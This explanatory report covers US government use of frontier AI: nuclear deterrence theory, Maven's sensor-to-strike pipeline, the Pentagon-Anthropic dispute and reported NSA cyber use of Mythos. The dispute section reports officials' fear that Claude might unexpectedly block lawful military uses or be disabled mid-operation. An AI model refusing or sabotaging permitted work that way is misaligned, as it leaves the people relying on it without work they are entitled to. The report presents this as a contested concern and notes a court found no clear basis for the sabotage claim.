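# Frontier AI in US Defence and Government Agencies, and Whether It Could Give a Decisive Strategic Advantage

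## Decisive strategic advantage and nuclear deterrence

A major open question in national security is whether a state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) could dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons. US defence, intelligence and civilian agencies now use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One argument for hurrying is that an AI lead (the time by which the AI actually available to one country is ahead of that available to another) might give a country power over others. How much power depends heavily on nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging an adversary from attacking, or from other unwelcome acts, by threatening nuclear retaliation.

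Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed AI and nuclear deterrence in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. They think that while deterrence holds, AI may bring its owner very large economic and military gains without letting it dictate to a major nuclear power. If AI undermines deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce its adversaries with no serious check. Much of the argument therefore depends on how nuclear deterrence works and what it would take to break it.

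### What would make an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant paraphrased it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom was referring to an AI, or the project controlling one, that surpasses all others. He tied the idea to what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

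In arguments about states, a "decisive strategic advantage" means a margin of power large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain this advantage and neutralise its opponents' defences with few resources.

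Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. The blogger Pimpale combines the two in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. This argument has some merit, since an empty threat compels nobody. But the evidence is easier to judge if the definition keeps the two separate, because whether one state could disarm another is largely a technical question, while whether its leaders would dare to try is a political one.

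*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, describes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still worked. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. Its examples of this are ocean surveillance good enough to reveal nuclear submarines, a way of pinpointing mobile missile launchers, and missile defence that removes an adversary's ability to strike back.

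The level a weapon belongs to depends on whether the victim can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, not on how destructive the weapon is. A cyberattack that blacked out a whole country would be subnuclear if the victim could still launch its nuclear missiles, whereas a quiet intrusion that blocked launch orders would be a step towards monopoly. Only a strategic monopoly meets the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because under subnuclear dominance the loser can still respond with nuclear weapons. In practice, the boundary is less firm. A government that had just lost its power grid might resort to nuclear threats, and a state with subnuclear dominance would have to consider that risk each time it used its advantage.

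### Second strikes and mutual assured destruction

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued that a state can deter an attack only if it could still hit back afterwards. Many politicians and writers in the 1950s believed that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough by themselves to keep the peace. Wohlstetter called what was needed "a capability to strike second". It is now usually called second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of one's own. If two states both have it, attacking first is suicidal, a condition called mutual assured destruction.

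Wohlstetter criticised the journalist Richard Rovere for supposing that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Rovere had assumed that the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter replied that even if the Americans dispersed the ten aircraft and put them in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving an attack on that scale was about one in a million.

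Nine years later Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defence, made the idea the centre of official policy. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike, and added that a potential aggressor has to believe in it. According to the speech, US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. A Soviet attack would therefore have had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to leave fewer than 400.

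Some simple arithmetic shows why survival counts for more than size. The number of warheads that land in a retaliatory strike is roughly

*N* × *s* × *p*

where *N* is the number a state has before the attack, *s* the share that survives it, and *p* the share of the survivors that gets through the attacker's defences. Take invented figures and leave defences aside. A state with 2,000 warheads, of which 1% survive, has 20 left. A state with 200, half of them safely at sea, has 100. Numbers still matter, since a government that fears for its weapons can build more of them, but they can be a poor guide to who deters whom. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, came to a similar view of the US and Soviet arsenals: the types and posture of the forces affected stability more than the totals did, and cuts alone might even make matters worse.

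Governments protect *s* mainly by keeping different kinds of weapon in different places. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets out the usual structure, which strategists call a triad:

- **Land-based missiles.** Some sit in hardened silos, ready to fire but at fixed positions. Others ride on mobile launchers, large trucks that survive by moving and hiding, although in peacetime they mostly stay in garrison.
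- **Submarines.** They are by far the hardest of the three to find, but they are expensive to run, and most countries keep only a fraction of theirs on patrol at any time.
- **Bombers.** They can take off at fairly short notice and, unlike missiles, turn back.

Not every country has all of these. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China have road-mobile launchers, but the United States has none because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, the American public would not have put up with nuclear missiles being driven around its cities. A mix is valuable because each part is vulnerable to something different. An attacker that learned to follow submarines would still have to deal with the trucks and silos at the same moment.

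The United States and Russia show how a second-strike capability helps the weaker side. The US economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's estimate, and US conventional forces are far superior. Yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Moscow cares about most, because Russia can always take steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation or an accident. Winter-Levy draws on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who argue that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", that is, on which side cares more about the outcome and which will run the greater risk. A stronger state can still use sanctions, pressure and even war against a nuclear power, but there is a limit to what it can demand when that power's territory or the survival of its regime is at stake.

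If that is right, an AI lead that only made the United States richer and its conventional forces stronger would widen a lead over Russia that is already large but not enough for a decisive advantage. This comparison applies only while Russia's second-strike capability is secure, and does not show what would happen if that capability were in doubt.

### Three routes to cancelling a second strike

Lalwani describes three ways a state could put a rival's ability to retaliate in doubt. The first is to destroy the rival's weapons before it can use them, which requires finding every submarine and mobile launcher as well as hitting the silos. The second is to disable nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, networks, command posts and people that detect an attack and pass on orders to nuclear forces, so that the surviving weapons are not launched. The third is to intercept what the rival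 launches, with missile defences good enough that its threat to retaliate loses credibility. AI might conceivably help with all three, for instance by picking out launchers in satellite data, finding weaknesses in military networks or telling warheads from decoys.

Long before frontier AI, Wohlstetter named six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. Three match Lalwani's routes: surviving the attack, making and communicating the decision to retaliate, and penetrating the enemy's active defences. The others are running the force affordably and without accidents in peacetime, having enough fuel to reach enemy territory, and destroying the target despite shelters or evacuation. Lalwani's routes leave out the problem raised by this last hurdle. A state with enough shelters might decide that it could survive retaliation, as Pimpale also notes, and a dictator indifferent to the population's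 fate might not need the shelters.

A disarming first strike destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. Nuclear primacy is the ability to carry out such a strike. An attacker could achieve it by combining several partly successful methods, because their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival has 1,000 warheads, a first strike destroys 90% of them, and missile defence stops 90% of the remainder, so that ten arrive. If a cyberattack also reduces the chance that the launch order gets through to 10%, the expected number of arriving warheads falls to one. That average is misleading, because the attacker would face a 90% chance that no warheads arrive and a 10% chance of ten nuclear explosions on its own territory.

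There is an old dispute over whether a strike that destroyed most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be worth much. According to Winter-Levy, the prevailing view among academics is that even destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. The opposing view, known as damage limitation, holds that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. US policy has long leaned towards the second view without giving up the first. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara designed US strategic forces around both "Assured Destruction" and "Damage Limiting". The dispute matters for AI because an AI lead could plausibly help the United States limit the damage from retaliation well before it could prevent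 retaliation entirely. Political leaders ultimately decide how much damage is unacceptable, and their judgement would vary with the stakes and the leader.

This reflects a wider disagreement about what nuclear weapons changed. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the theory of the nuclear revolution, according to which nuclear weapons made military victory between nuclear-armed states impossible. If so, arms races should lose their purpose, and allies and strategic territory should matter less. Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber with Daryl Press have all challenged core parts of the theory in books published since 2020. They can point to a good deal of Cold War history in which American officials did not treat the question as settled.

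### Nuclear primacy in the Cold War

For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. People still disagree about whether this was a decisive strategic advantage. In Grace's reading group, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly rebuilding its small stock of bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can test either claim, but the second is hard to dismiss. The United States did not try, and Winter-Levy says this was because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want another war.

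In the 1950s the United States had a large lead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons, and Pimpale counts part of the decade as a brief window of nuclear primacy. The American Prospect (1994) reported that from 1957 the US military prepared plans for a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union, based on a growing lead in land-based missiles. Military and intelligence leaders presented an assessment of those plans to President Kennedy in July 1961. However, the excerpts in the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014), from a briefing Kennedy heard on 20 July 1961, depict a Soviet surprise attack on the United States.

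Those excerpts come from a series of secret yearly studies of nuclear war, which show the US advantage disappearing. In the 1958 study, a Soviet attack killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, yet the balance of strength afterwards still favoured the United States. In the 1962 study, the US military posture "would remain superior". A year later the analysts found no advantage for either side, even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". Even in the earlier studies, the United States could come out ahead after losing more than a quarter of its population, which is far from being able to impose its will with acceptable losses.

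A first strike came closest to serious discussion during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes a study by White House staff member Carl Kaysen, who proposed planning for a limited strike on the handful of Soviet long-range missiles in case the crisis turned violent. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, did not trust the intelligence estimate that Moscow had only about 20 launch pads, and Kaysen acknowledged the risks and uncertainties. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff tacitly rejected the proposal. Kennedy instead approved an October speech that publicized how strongly the United States could retaliate.

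Hopes of nuclear primacy returned in the 1980s. According to Pimpale, a secret 1983 government study suggested that, on generous assumptions, the new and very accurate MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy had also become good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues from this history that submarines and mobile missiles were much easier to track and target than most experts have accepted. Winter-Levy accepts much of its account of the submarines but says the advantage was never great enough for a disarming first strike.

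The idea persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States was again close to nuclear primacy, this time over both Russia and China. They argued that the US arsenal was improving while Russia's decayed and China's modernised slowly. Pimpale, who believes that AI could make a disarming first strike feasible, concedes that their paper rests on several optimistic assumptions.

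## Where US agencies use frontier AI

In the US government, military staff use frontier AI to draft documents, analysts use it to sort intelligence, planners use it to prepare strikes, and cyber agencies use it to look for flaws in software. These known uses fall far short of a disarming first strike. The Defense Department began buying frontier AI on a large scale in July 2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department has not published the full range of uses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic has said that its Claude models help with intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

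### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of War to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who reports progress every month. Each project's intended users had six months to give a first demonstration.

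| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technologists try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, support battle management from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations of combat against opponents who also have AI |
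| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Faster conversion of technical intelligence into weapons, "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | A change in deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Leading commercial models for all staff, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | A standard method for building and deploying AI agents securely |

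Project Grant is the only one of the seven projects concerned with deterrence. Hegseth described it in one vague sentence and did not mention nuclear weapons. He also referred to further projects in a classified annex, so readers cannot tell from the public text whether the department is working on AI for nuclear missions.

Much of the rest is about speed. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, which Hegseth made a primary criterion for future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Future funding for AI projects depends mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". Use is much easier to measure than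 impact, so the department may reward projects just for being widely used.

Hegseth accepted more risk in return for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system behaves as people intend. He offered no evidence for this, and it is unlikely to hold equally for every use. The memorandum has the same rule for drafting and targeting assistants, although odd mistakes that are a nuisance in drafting could get people killed in targeting.

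Hegseth also wanted models without supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to the department's contracts for AI services. Within weeks, the department was in a dispute over the clause with Anthropic, whose model it relied on for classified work.

### GenAI.mil

Most of the department's staff are likely to encounter frontier AI through GenAI.mil, a portal for its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The 3 million figure covers everyone the portal is meant for, whether or not they use it. The department announced the portal in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026.

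Typical tasks are ordinary office work. Staff can use the military version of ChatGPT to work on planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. They can also upload files, organise projects and set up custom versions for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, which is well short of the "all classification levels" that Hegseth called for.

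The portal also shows how far practice can lag behind a 30-day target. In December 2025, officials said that other models would soon follow Gemini. By June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT arrived at the end of August. The portal took more than eight months to go from one supplier to three, although updating a model from an existing supplier should be quicker than adding a new supplier.

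Opinions among users differ. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) spoke to officials at a defence conference in September. One had told their team not to bring in any work that they had not put through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. Other staff may have had better tools, since a GenAI.mil task force was training sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July. Two anonymous accounts cannot show what most users think, but the second official's complaint is specific and bears on the size of the US lead, which depends on the AI that people can actually use.

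In October Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg also ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of an Air Force AI system that helps decide how secret information is. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the department has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials could make. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that too much secrecy is a problem, but warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do and that an adversary might infer something sensitive by combining many individually harmless releases. The department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the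 trial will use.

### How Maven gets from sensor data to a strike

Frontier AI comes closest to combat in the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that shows commanders a digital map of their theatre. The US military had it in every regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Feinberg announced plans to make it a "program of record", which would give it stable funding. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number of users at roughly 80,000. That figure is extrapolated from the more than 20,000 users Maven reportedly had in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

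A language model is only one part of the system. Public descriptions suggest a sequence roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones and other sources send data to the platform.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that could be military targets. This software is a separate and more specialised kind of AI than a language model.
3. Maven places these detections on the shared map, together with other intelligence.
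4. A language model helps analysts to sort and interpret the material, much of which is text. An analyst might ask it to summarise everything known about one building.
5. The platform helps staff to assemble a list of proposed targets and a course of action for each, such as which unit should strike it and with what.
6. A person approves or rejects the target.
7. The platform passes the order to the weapon.

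The main change is that all of this can happen in one place, as Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, demonstrated in March 2026 in remarks reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Before Maven, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and getting from a detection to a strike took hours. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers approved targets on a phone or tablet, according to Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*.

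It is not publicly known how much the language model contributes to the fifth step. Even a model that only summarises reports can influence which buildings go on the list, because an analyst who reads the summary may never see what it left out. The quality of the human decision in the sixth step is therefore limited by the material the decision-maker receives and the time they have to check it.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets, and calls targeting a process. He also says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut staff time per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar has an interest in making the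 product sound fast, and other people may review the plan afterwards. But if nobody does, 14 seconds is too short to examine the evidence for a target, even if a human formally approves each one.

### What Anthropic and the department disagreed about

In early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026) in March. It was also the model inside Maven. The military reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid. This escalated existing tensions, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

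Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which identify and fire on targets without human input, and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says Anthropic was particularly concerned about the military analysing location records, financial information and other large datasets that it buys commercially. If the military can lawfully buy such data, a contract that allows any lawful use may well allow it to search the data with Claude, which helps explain why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic. The company also argued that its technology was not reliable enough for either use, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

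The department wanted to be free to use the software for all lawful purposes. An official told Axios of a concern that Claude might unexpectedly block certain applications. *DOD says Anthropic's red lines make it an unacceptable risk* reports that the department went further in court, raising the possibility that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" during combat operations. A serious argument supports the department's position. Elected governments and the law normally decide what an army may do, and a commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to check whether a supplier's terms of service allow it. A company that can refuse one use might also refuse others later.

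Anthropic's two limits were narrow, and the company stated them openly before signing anything new. The department could have declined the terms and bought from another company, but its dependence on a single model made that difficult. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute. A second supplier would have addressed most of the risk the department described.

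Hegseth instead gave Anthropic an ultimatum. He met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, he said the company would prefer to keep serving the department with the two safeguards in place, and would otherwise help it switch to another provider without disrupting operations.

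### The ban and the courts

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. These dates come from the later appeals court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

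The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. As quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), she found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process before acting. She saw no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and concluded that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of the company. The order blocks the label under one of the two laws, the instruction to all agencies to cut ties, and the attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. It does not require the department to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the government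 may reject a supplier's terms, as any customer may, but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for offering them.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department on 25 September, in a case concerning a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute together gave the department enough reason to think the model might be unreliable in military operations. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the California ruling remained in effect.

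The two rulings can coexist for now. The department may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including when contractors use those systems, but it cannot enforce the much wider boycott it announced in February.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for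 a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflicting decision in California give the judges obvious reasons to rehear the case.

### Replacing Claude on classified systems

The department kept removing Claude throughout the litigation. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, that the Maven work had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Jeong (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was about a month after the 180-day limit, reportedly because so many systems contained Claude.

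The replacements are models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. People who build applications on Palantir's platform choose among them. Sankar said on 11 October that the change had not affected operations. Michael claimed that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

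Michael is defending the department's decision, and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, so both have reasons to say this. No independent comparison of the old and new arrangements has appeared. If Michael and Palantir are broadly right, frontier models from different companies are close substitutes for this kind of work, and the military loses little when it drops one. The official who did four hours of work in 20 minutes with Claude at home was comparing it with a much more restricted government system, so that story does not contradict them.

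### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks, kept using Anthropic's technology during the ban. It had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted access to the model for fear that criminals would use it to find and exploit security flaws.

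Axios reported the NSA's use of Mythos in April. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency. It is uncertain what they do there. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the work as offensive. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Syzov, 2026), which relays the same Financial Times report, notes that it was unclear whether the engineers or the model actively took part in hacking. By August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) had reported that the agency was secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. All these accounts are second-hand, and the original stories relied at least partly on anonymous sources.

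The NSA's behaviour weakens the department's case against Anthropic. If officials really feared that the company would sabotage its products, it would be strange to let its engineers work inside one of the country's most secretive agencies. The danger may depend on the task, however. If Mythos stopped working during a search for software flaws, the agency would lose time, but if a model failed in the middle of a battle, people might die. The agency may also have accepted the risk because it had no good alternative. In that case, frontier models are less interchangeable for cyber operations than they seem to be for sorting intelligence.

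### Civilian agencies

Hegseth's memorandum applies only to the Defense Department. Civilian agencies follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, which issued two main memoranda in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* tells agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, remove obstacles to adoption and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. It also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, monitor them, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

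The second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of AI in Government*, favours buying American products, directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, and bars companies from training public models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 the budget office also required language models bought by agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral, which resembles Hegseth's demand for models without ideological "tuning". The two April memoranda exempt national security systems, so the civilian safeguards for high-impact AI do not cover systems like Maven, where mistakes could be deadliest.

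The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made frontier models almost free to try. In August and September 2025 it announced deals that charged each agency $1 for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, 47 cents for Google's and 42 cents for xAI's. It also launched USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can test models from several companies. The limited-time introductory prices removed cost as a reason to wait, but they are a poor guide to what the government will pay once its staff depend on the products.

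The inventories show fast growth from a low base. The government-wide list for 2024 contains more than 1,700 uses of AI, many of which involve older and simpler kinds of machine learning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 selected agencies had 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Their uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32 to 282. Those counts predate the cheap deals, so they almost certainly understate present use. A chatbot with thousands of users and a small experiment also count as one entry each.

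In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant that helps staff summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. A year later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, was using Mythos to search government code for serious flaws. The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) attributed this to unnamed sources and could not establish how much code the agency had covered. This is probably the known civilian use that matters most for national power, because the ability to find flaws for repair can also be used to find flaws to attack in a rival's software.

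### Early access and export controls

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

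Washington's export controls also affected American intelligence, although such controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 while using it to look for software weaknesses, according to the California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a text from the Russian state broadcaster RT that relays a New York Times report. RT has an obvious motive to publicise American disarray, but the timing fits the model's withdrawal. During the cutoff, the agency could not use the best American model.

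Early access could in principle give agencies a head start of up to a month over foreign governments that have to wait for the public release. That head start has some value in cyber operations, where an agency can start using a model almost at once, but much less for a portal that took over eight months to add a second supplier. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which agencies get early access or what they do with it.

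## The argument that government adoption shifts the balance of power

Supporters of rapid adoption, which means putting AI into an organisation's daily work, think national power depends less on who invents the best AI than on who puts it to use. They base this view on delays in installing models. A month's early access to a model, for example, is of little use to an agency that needs eight months to install it. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

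### From similar models to unequal power

The argument starts from the claim that rivals' models are nearly as good as America's. According to a 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the best open Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind, while armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. If so, a modest difference in adoption time can outweigh the whole lead in models:

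lead in use = lead in models − (own adoption delay − rival's adoption delay)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has a model six months before China has an equivalent one, but takes three years to bring it into general military use, while China takes two. Because China needs a year less for adoption, it would have the technology in general military use six months before the United States.

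Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that fields them sooner, supplies them with operational data, connects them to its command systems and is willing to rely on them. A better model does not make up for weakness in these areas. It cannot analyse radar records it has no access to, and it saves little time if an officer has to copy its answers into another system by hand. People also need practice to learn when to trust a model. Organisations that adopt models early make their mistakes sooner, so a late adopter can fall behind even with the better model.

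Both parts of this argument are open to dispute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives American models a clear lead in overall performance and describes Chinese labs as short of computing power. That shortage would hamper adoption too, because running AI for a whole army takes a lot of chips. It is also unclear who is ahead in adoption. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI across factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in the world with 28% adoption, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. These figures are civilian, and Singapore's higher rate does not make it a stronger military power than the United States, because adoption at most multiplies the resources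 a country already has.

### The Pentagon's reasoning

Hegseth's January memorandum for the Department of War applies the argument to the US military. He expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and believes the United States starts with advantages in computing, models, entrepreneurship and capital. It also has data from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which he considers an advantage that a rival cannot buy. He thinks the weak point is the department's own rules on data sharing, testing, contracts and hiring, which keep people from using what the country already has.

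He therefore wants officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", small teams to compete with one another, and developers to release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also tells staff to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when they first set it up, since adding AI to old routines will not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael also thinks the department has historically deployed too little AI.

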